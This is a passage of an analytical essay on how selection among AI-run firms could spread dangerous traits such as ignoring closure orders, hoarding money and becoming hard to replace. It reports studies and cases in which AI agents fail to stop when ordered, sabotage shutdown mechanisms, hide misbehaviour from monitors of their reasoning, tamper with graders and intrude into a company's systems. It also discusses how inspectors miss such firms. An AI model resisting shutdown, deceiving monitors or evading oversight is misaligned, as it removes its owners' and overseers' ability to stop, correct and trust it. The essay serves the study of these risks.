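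Gradual disempowerment therefore does not require inheritance between organizations, and it hardly requires organizations to fail. This makes it harder to prevent than the processes in the other arguments. A ban on copying AI-run firms would stop the process in the imitation row, but managers could still produce the same result by adjusting their own firms. Laws that apply to every firm, such as a requirement that people make certain decisions, would work against all three processes, as long as governments still had reasons to pass and enforce them.

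The argument's weakest premise is that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need human labor. Pensioners keep their votes and property when they stop working, and governments still listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one can weaken human influence in the others. But selection among organizations doesn't settle how far votes and property rights would survive if institutions no longer depended on people economically, because that is a political question.

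### A model in which selection can favour alignment

Lo and Zhao address the same question of dependence in a draft dated 18 November 2026. Their model shows that natural selection can sometimes favour AIs that help people. The unit of AI in the model is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power, and instances that share a behavioural policy form a lineage. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. A lineage's policy determines f, the share of its instances that are aligned.

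Helping people costs growth in normal times. But with probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure hits every instance in a lineage at once. Humans can then restore some of them. If they restore only aligned instances, and the lineage has no way to restore itself, its long-run growth rate per generation is

p log(f·h) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

where h is the number of instances that survive a shock per restored instance, and m is the growth factor of a self-directed instance in a normal generation. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), and so f = p/c. If p/c is more than 1, selection favours full alignment.

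If the chance of a shock is 2% and a service uses 5% of resources, selection favours a lineage in which 40% of instances help people. A lineage in which no instances help people would grow faster until the first shock and then disappear. Alignment works like insurance, and selection favours only as much of it as the lineage's long-run growth justifies.

The protection is fragile. If humans are right 90% of the time about which instances to help, the favoured share falls from 40% to 28%, because some of the help goes to self-directed instances. Below about 78% accuracy, the share falls to zero. It also falls when a lineage develops the ability to restore itself. At 90% accuracy, the share is 3% if this self-restoration capacity is one fifth as large as the human one, and zero if it is one quarter as large.

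Humans can also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what an instance gives up by serving people, selection favours full alignment. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of an instance's normal yield would be enough. Selection does not favour alignment if aligned AIs make people richer and people then support all AIs equally, because a lineage that never helped gains as much as one that did. AIs' dependence on people is therefore not enough to make them serve people, which adds a condition to the opening step of the gradual disempowerment argument.

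The model assumes reproduction and inheritance throughout. Designers determine how faithfully policies pass from one generation to the next, and some lineages outgrow others over many generations. This description would fit an owner who opens firm after firm with the same instructions and AI model, but not an industry whose founders all start afresh.

Part of the result would hold without reproduction. In a closed cohort of AI-run firms, a supplier's collapse could threaten all of them, and customers or governments might rescue only those that had served them well. Sorting would then favour helpful firms. It would even favour full alignment over the 40% in the example, because the only disadvantage of helping in the model is slower growth, and a closed cohort doesn't grow. This holds only if the service doesn't use up the reserves a firm needs to stay open, and if some helpful firms already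 exist.

Lo and Zhao doubt that these conditions would last long. As AIs multiply, a limited human capacity to restore them covers a smaller fraction, which can remove the incentive to help even if the technology doesn't change. Judging AIs also takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave the work to others. Selection may also favour too little alignment for humans to survive. But when AIs can't recover without people, a shrinking human population also weakens the AIs, which in this model prevents them from driving humans to extinction.

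In the model, human control can help if penalties are strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but very strong penalties can make it more advantageous to fake compliance or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. If people later lift the restrictions, alignment erodes unless something else rewards it.

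Evasion can arise without competition between lineages. Lo and Zhao also describe an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No market had sorted these agents, and no firm had passed instructions to another. An AI-run organization could acquire such behaviour on its first day from the model it rents, and selection would then be needed only to explain whether the behaviour lasts and spreads.

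### The arguments compared

| Argument | Conclusion | Process required | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel and colleagues | Surviving A-corps will have coherent goals | Survival sorting | New founders don't swamp the effect |
| Hendrycks | The most influential AIs could become selfish | Sorting to make existing selfishness common; inheritance or a substitute to increase it | Competition will outweigh human choices about which AIs to copy |
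| Müller and colleagues, ecosystem scenario | AIs will evolve to escape control | Cumulative selection | AIs that can copy themselves will also pass on useful differences |
| Müller and colleagues, breeder scenario | Selection for intelligence will erode control | Inheritance or repeated design | Abler AIs are harder to control |
| Boudry and Friederich | Human selection will keep AIs docile | Inheritance under human control, or design | Owners can see harmful traits and will select against them |
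| Ely and Szentes | Machines that favour machines can displace efficient ones | Reproduction with inheritance among machines | Firms can't tell which machines distort production |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions will drift away from human interests | Mainly deliberate adjustment; failure and imitation can add to it | Institutions stop serving people when they no longer need their work |
| Lo and Zhao | Selection can favour AIs that help people | Inheritance over many generations; sorting gives part of the result | People will keep directing their help to the AIs that deserve it |

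## When sorting alone favours dangerous traits

Survival sorting can make a dangerous trait more common among AI-run firms without any copying if four conditions hold:

1. Some firms already have the trait.
2. They keep it for long enough that failures can act on it.
3. Firms that have it close less often than others.
4. Whoever closes firms does not target it.

The last condition overlaps with the one before it, since firms that attract inspectors will probably not close less often than other firms. It is listed separately because owners and governments can change it. Sorting can also favour a dangerous trait that only accompanies whatever keeps a firm open, as poor accuracy accompanied low token use in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

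At least three traits could meet these conditions. A firm may keep trading after its owner has ordered it to wind down. It may hoard far more money than its business needs. Or it may make itself hard to replace, for example by running a customer's accounts in a way that only its own agents understand.

### Simple traits are more likely to be there already

A founder can create any of these traits with one line of instructions, or by leaving out a line that would have prevented it. Elaborate traits are much less likely to be present at the start. Suppose each of several features appears in one firm in 100, independently of the others. Among 10,000 firms, about 100 will have any given feature and about one will have a given pair. The chance that at least one firm has a given set of three is about 1%.

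In a refilled population, a trait's share depends on how often it arises and how long the firms that have it last. According to the website Frozen Evolution, structures that arise often tend to be simple, but durable ones need not be. Firms that ignore closure orders could both arise often and last long.

### How an ordinary goal can lead to the same traits

An AI agent may also adopt these traits because it has worked out that they are useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the usual argument. An AI that has shut down can't achieve most goals, so staying on is useful for a wide range of them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The general idea that very different goals call for the same means is called instrumental convergence.

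Arbel and colleagues apply the idea to money. An agent that manages a warehouse needs stock and computing power, so it has a reason to guard its firm's funds even if it doesn't care about its own existence. It would also have a reason to keep the firm open and to make it hard to replace. An agent can have these reasons without a history of selection. They also weaken the arithmetic about rare combinations, because an agent that sees why it should keep trading may see at the same time why it should save.

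*The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's case for expecting docile AIs, does not address this possibility. It covers only drives that natural selection might produce and leaves instrumental convergence out of scope.

The argument for instrumental convergence has gaps, however. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent can have conflicting goals. Staying on may help with one of them, but we can't tell what the agent will do without knowing its other goals and how much weight each has. If an agent cares about filling orders but cares more about following its owner's instructions, it will close the shop when the owner tells it to.

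A mathematical version of the argument has a similar weakness. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a result by Turner and colleagues, who showed in a simple model that the best policies for most goals tend to avoid shutdown because shutdown closes off every other option. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, including shutdown. If we pick its goal at random, without favouring any state, shutdown will be the best outcome for only one goal in ten. But developers don't pick goals at random, and an agent trained to stop on request could rank shutdown first whenever someone asks for it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, which would cover hoarding, but they don't argue for this at length.

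*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that continuing to run isn't always useful, since the task may be finished or another system may be able to take over. An agent that would do better by continuing resists shutdown only if it acts on that preference and has some means of affecting whether it stops. An agent with access to a firm's bank account has more of these means than most agents do.

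An agent can also fail to shut down even if it does not value survival as a means to anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers an AI whose user wants it to shut down. If training has taught the AI to treat useful steps as rewarding in themselves, it may earn reward for each step towards shutdown and so have a reason never to finish. An AI-run firm with this fault might spend years taking steps towards closing without actually closing.

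### How often agents ignore an order to stop

Current models sometimes fail to stop when ordered to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted an order to stop partway through recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the order came from a trusted operator. Each of seven models received 9,000 orders. Together, they failed to comply with 0.8% of orders in one set of tasks, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in a third.

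The table gives results for the third set, Terminal-Bench 2. For the last column, Biyani and colleagues planted a fake order in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the model was wrong to stop.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
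| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Firms that rent different models would therefore differ in this trait from their first day. But the differences depend on the setting. Qwen failed to stop only 0.9% of the time on another set of programming tasks, so a firm's resistance might change when its work changes.

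Models often gave reasons that came from ordinary goals. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the set of tasks, the model explained that the task took priority. In other cases, its reason was to finish work that was nearly done. When an order to stop mentioned that the token budget was almost used up, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

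Many models doubted that the order was genuine, which can be a good reason to carry on. But in recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. (Some of the failures in these sessions were harmless mistakes, in which the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.)

Doubting orders can also protect a firm. Without a signature check, the models that best obeyed real orders tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones. If hoaxers sent fake closure orders to AI-run firms, the obedient firms would close first, and sorting would favour the disobedient ones even though no owner wanted that. Signed orders would remove much of the disobedient firms' advantage.

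The tests measured only a reply to a message, and a model that ignores a message can't necessarily stop its owner from switching it off. Older tests by Palisade Research, cited by Arbel and colleagues, came closer to active resistance. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

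### Ten thousand firms and an inspector

Suppose 50 of 10,000 AI-run firms resist closure, no firm changes, and no new ones open. Each year, 95% of the resistant firms survive, compared with 80% of the others. These rates would arise if bankruptcy closed 5% of all firms each year and owners ordered about 16% of the rest to wind down, but the resistant firms always evaded the order.

After ten years, about 30 of the 50 remain among some 1,100 firms. Their share has risen from 0.5% to 2.7%, even though their number has fallen.

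Adding a yearly inspection that closes 30% of the resisting firms and no others would lower a resisting firm's chance of surviving the year to 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. After ten years, fewer than one of the 50 would be expected to remain. The table shows the effect of other inspection rates.

| Resisting firms closed by inspectors each year | Resisting firms left after ten years | Their share of all firms |
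|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 16% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.1% |

The share of resisting firms stays at 0.5% when inspectors close about 16% of them a year, the same rate at which owners close obedient firms. To make resistance rarer, inspectors have to close resisting firms at a higher rate than that, but they can still miss most of them in any one year.

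Inspectors have to be able to tell resisting firms apart from others. If they closed 30% of all firms at random each year, only about 31 firms would be left after ten years. Fewer than one of these would be expected to resist, but the expected share would still be 2.7%, the same as without inspection. Whether a dangerous trait becomes more or less common depends on which firms close, so a high closure rate does nothing to reverse the trend if closures are unrelated to the trait.

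A broad shutdown can favour firms that are harder to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until July 1. A firm that depended on one of these models would have stopped working, however obedient it was, while a firm that could switch to another supplier would have carried on. The ability to switch would also make that firm harder to close by cutting off its model.

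The example assumes that the 50 firms always evade their owners, which goes far beyond what Biyani and colleagues found. Suppose instead that the firms ignore 11.7% of orders, Qwen's rate in the table, and that owners never repeat an order. The firms' yearly survival would be 81.8% instead of 95%, and their share would rise only from 0.5% to 0.6% in ten years. If owners gave each order twice and the refusals were independent, the advantage would almost disappear. Occasional disobedience therefore gives firms too small an advantage for sorting to spread it far, and the danger would come from firms that resist consistently.

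### Three kinds of harm

A growing share of dangerous firms matters more for some harms than for others. A single firm can be enough to cause some harms. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were all part of one organization's test. The risk of harms like this depends on how many dangerous firms there are and how long they stay open, not on their share of all firms.

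Suppose each resisting firm has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If the 50 resisting firms closed as often as ordinary ones, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 20%. Because they last longer, the chance is about 33%. The 30% inspection lowers it to about 14%. Sorting increases this risk but does not create it, since the chance is already about 5% in the first year, before any firm has closed.

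The risk can grow if new firms keep arriving. If founders replace every firm that closes, and one new firm in 200 resists closure, the number of resisting firms will rise from 50 to about 110 in ten years and eventually to nearly 200. The yearly chance of a catastrophe will then be about 18%, whereas it would have stayed at 5% if resisting firms lasted no longer than others. This happens even though nobody has copied a resisting firm and they still make up only about 2% of the population.

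Other harms occur only when many firms behave the same way. One firm that hoards cash does little damage to an economy, but if half of all firms did so, suppliers and workers might run short of money. In the closed cohort of 10,000, resisting firms take about 31 years to reach half the population, and by then only about 21 firms are left. If customers disappeared along with the firms that served them, resisting firms would make up half of a tiny industry.

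That result changes if the surviving firms grow. If they divide the customers of closed firms equally, the industry keeps its original size, and ten resisting firms end up with half of it. Each would have nearly 500 times as many customers as it started with. Sorting and growth can therefore produce a harm that requires a large market share, without any new firms.

The time this takes depends on how fast the dangerous firms grow. If the resisting firms also grew 10% a year faster than the rest, they would have half the market after 20 years. If they grew 10% a year more slowly, perhaps because they saved money that their rivals invested, they would need about 80 years. If they grew more than 16% a year more slowly, their market share would shrink even though they survived more often. This is a real possibility for hoarders. The European studies of human firms found that even productivity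 has only a weak effect on growth, so a trait that helps a firm survive may not help it grow.

A third group of harms requires ever stronger versions of the trait. Suppose the authorities can close any of the original 50 firms if they try hard enough, and a disaster would require a firm they can't close at all. Sorting can't produce such a firm, just as it couldn't raise selfishness above the highest level present at the start. But it can contribute indirectly, because resisting firms last four times as long as ordinary ones on average, which gives their agents more time to revise them.

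Müller and colleagues suggest how one harmful trait could lead to stronger ones. An AI that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which it may use to expand its capabilities. If it becomes able to make copies of itself that differ in heritable ways, cumulative selection can begin. In their account, deception doesn't have to evolve first, because training can produce it. A firm that had only survived by deceiving its owner, without reproducing, could therefore become the first in its population to reproduce.

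### A replicator that loses its brake

Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection concern complex adaptations, but simple traits can be dangerous even when those conditions aren't met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this objection in a comment on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He imagined tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit makes them stop. A mutation then gives one robot offspring without a working circuit, so they keep copying themselves and their numbers grow exponentially. A single step of selection produces this dramatic result without any complex adaptation evolving.

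In another example, Yudkowsky's post gives the time for one copy as 1,000 seconds. At that speed, and with enough raw material, a single robot without a brake would have about a trillion descendants after 40 doublings, or 11 hours.

The objection works against anyone who reads the post as a reason not to worry about simple traits. It conflicts less with the post itself, where Yudkowsky also says that self-copying machines could eat the whole Earth without evolving into anything interesting.

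However, Bostrom's example involves replication from the start. The brake matters only because the robots copy themselves, and the robot that loses it is dangerous only because its offspring lack it too. His other example, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, also depends on multiplication, since a rare type of space colonist comes to dominate the frontier by spreading faster than others. The two examples show that a dangerous trait doesn't have to be complex, but not that it can take over without reproduction.

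The difference is large in a closed cohort. Suppose one firm in 10,000 loses its instruction to close when its owner says so, and its yearly chance of survival rises to 95% while the others' stays at 80%. After ten years, there is a 60% chance that it is still open. If it is, it is still the only firm with this trait, among about 1,100 survivors.

A firm could become more like Bostrom's robots by growing. If it lost a limit on spending or on the number of agents it may run, it could keep buying computing power and adding agents until its money ran out. The agents would multiply inside one organization, which would be dangerous even without sorting among firms.

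### Why dangerous firms might close first

The example assumes that resisting firms survive more often, but real ones might not. Owners usually wind down firms that lose money, and a firm that ignores the order to close keeps losing money. If it has enough cash to cover six months of losses, ignoring the order keeps it running for about six months. Ignoring orders protects a firm for long only if the firm is profitable, in which case its owner has less reason to close it, or if it has also hoarded money.

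Liability could close dangerous firms sooner. When one of the A-corps proposed by Arbel and colleagues harms someone, a court can take its property, including the money that pays for its computing power. Its agents would gain little by hiding a copy of their model elsewhere, because the copy can do nothing until someone pays to run it. Banks would check an A-corp's digital key before making a payment, so they could refuse to deal with one that a court had dissolved.

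To reverse the trend in the example, lawsuits and other extra causes of closure would have to remove more than 16% of the resisting firms each year. That seems achievable for firms that regularly cause visible damage, but it is much harder for a firm that hoards for years and harms nobody until it causes a catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, with exceptions for cases such as fraud or too little capital, so victims of a catastrophe could be left unable to collect most of their damages. Liability also gives agents another reason to hoard, since a firm with large reserves can pay damages and stay open.

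Owners can screen for resistance before a firm opens, as one would expect from the domestication argument. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, when models could check signatures, four of the seven had a failure-to-stop rate of 1.1% or lower on each of two benchmarks. An owner who rented one of these would start with a more obedient firm. But owners who can't sign their orders have a reason to choose a less obedient model, because it is less likely to close the business when a stranger tells it to.

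Perez gives some evidence that harmful AI systems usually aren't stopped. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded reports of AI incidents, and in about 80% of the 1,213 reports that Perez retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for economic, informational and societal harms was mostly the legal or institutional means to order one. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical capacity. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance instruments that Perez surveyed contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

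These figures make it hard to assume that someone will close dangerous firms in time. They probably overstate the problem, though, because a record of harmful incidents leaves out systems stopped before they did harm. The figures also cover AI systems in general, and an owner who can close a firm may find it easier to act than a member of the public who has seen a harmful chatbot.

### What inspectors miss

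An inspection that catches 30% of resisting firms each year works well in the example because every resisting firm runs the same risk. If inspectors instead caught 60% of the firms in one half of the resisting group each year and none in the other half, the average would still start at 30%, so the first year's inspections would close as many firms as before. But after ten years about 15 of the 50 resisting firms would remain, instead of fewer than one, and their share of all firms would have risen to 1.4%.

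By the fifth year, the inspectors would probably find no resisting firms, although about 20 would still be open. If the inspectors took this as a sign of success and reduced their efforts, any new resisting firms would survive more easily. The same thing happened in the earlier example of firms that cheat their customers.

The rare failures that Müller and colleagues worry about are hard to detect even when nobody is hiding anything. If a model ignored one order in 10,000, and failures were independent, the 9,000 orders that Biyani and colleagues gave each model would have a 41% chance of revealing none. A tester would need about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A firm that received ten orders a day would have its first failure after about three years on average, but 1,000 such firms using the same model would together have about one a day.

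Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the study by Biyani and colleagues, outside judges found tests based on real developers' sessions harder to recognize as tests than those based on benchmarks. Inspectors who use realistic cases and several unrelated methods are therefore less likely to miss the same firms every year.

Perez proposes measures that rely less on an agent's cooperation, including a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI system at every site where that is possible, and emergency authority to order a halt at the level of infrastructure, such as cloud computing. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Defences like these can limit the damage from a firm that no inspector has identified, but they do little to change which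 firms survive, because the firm itself stays open.
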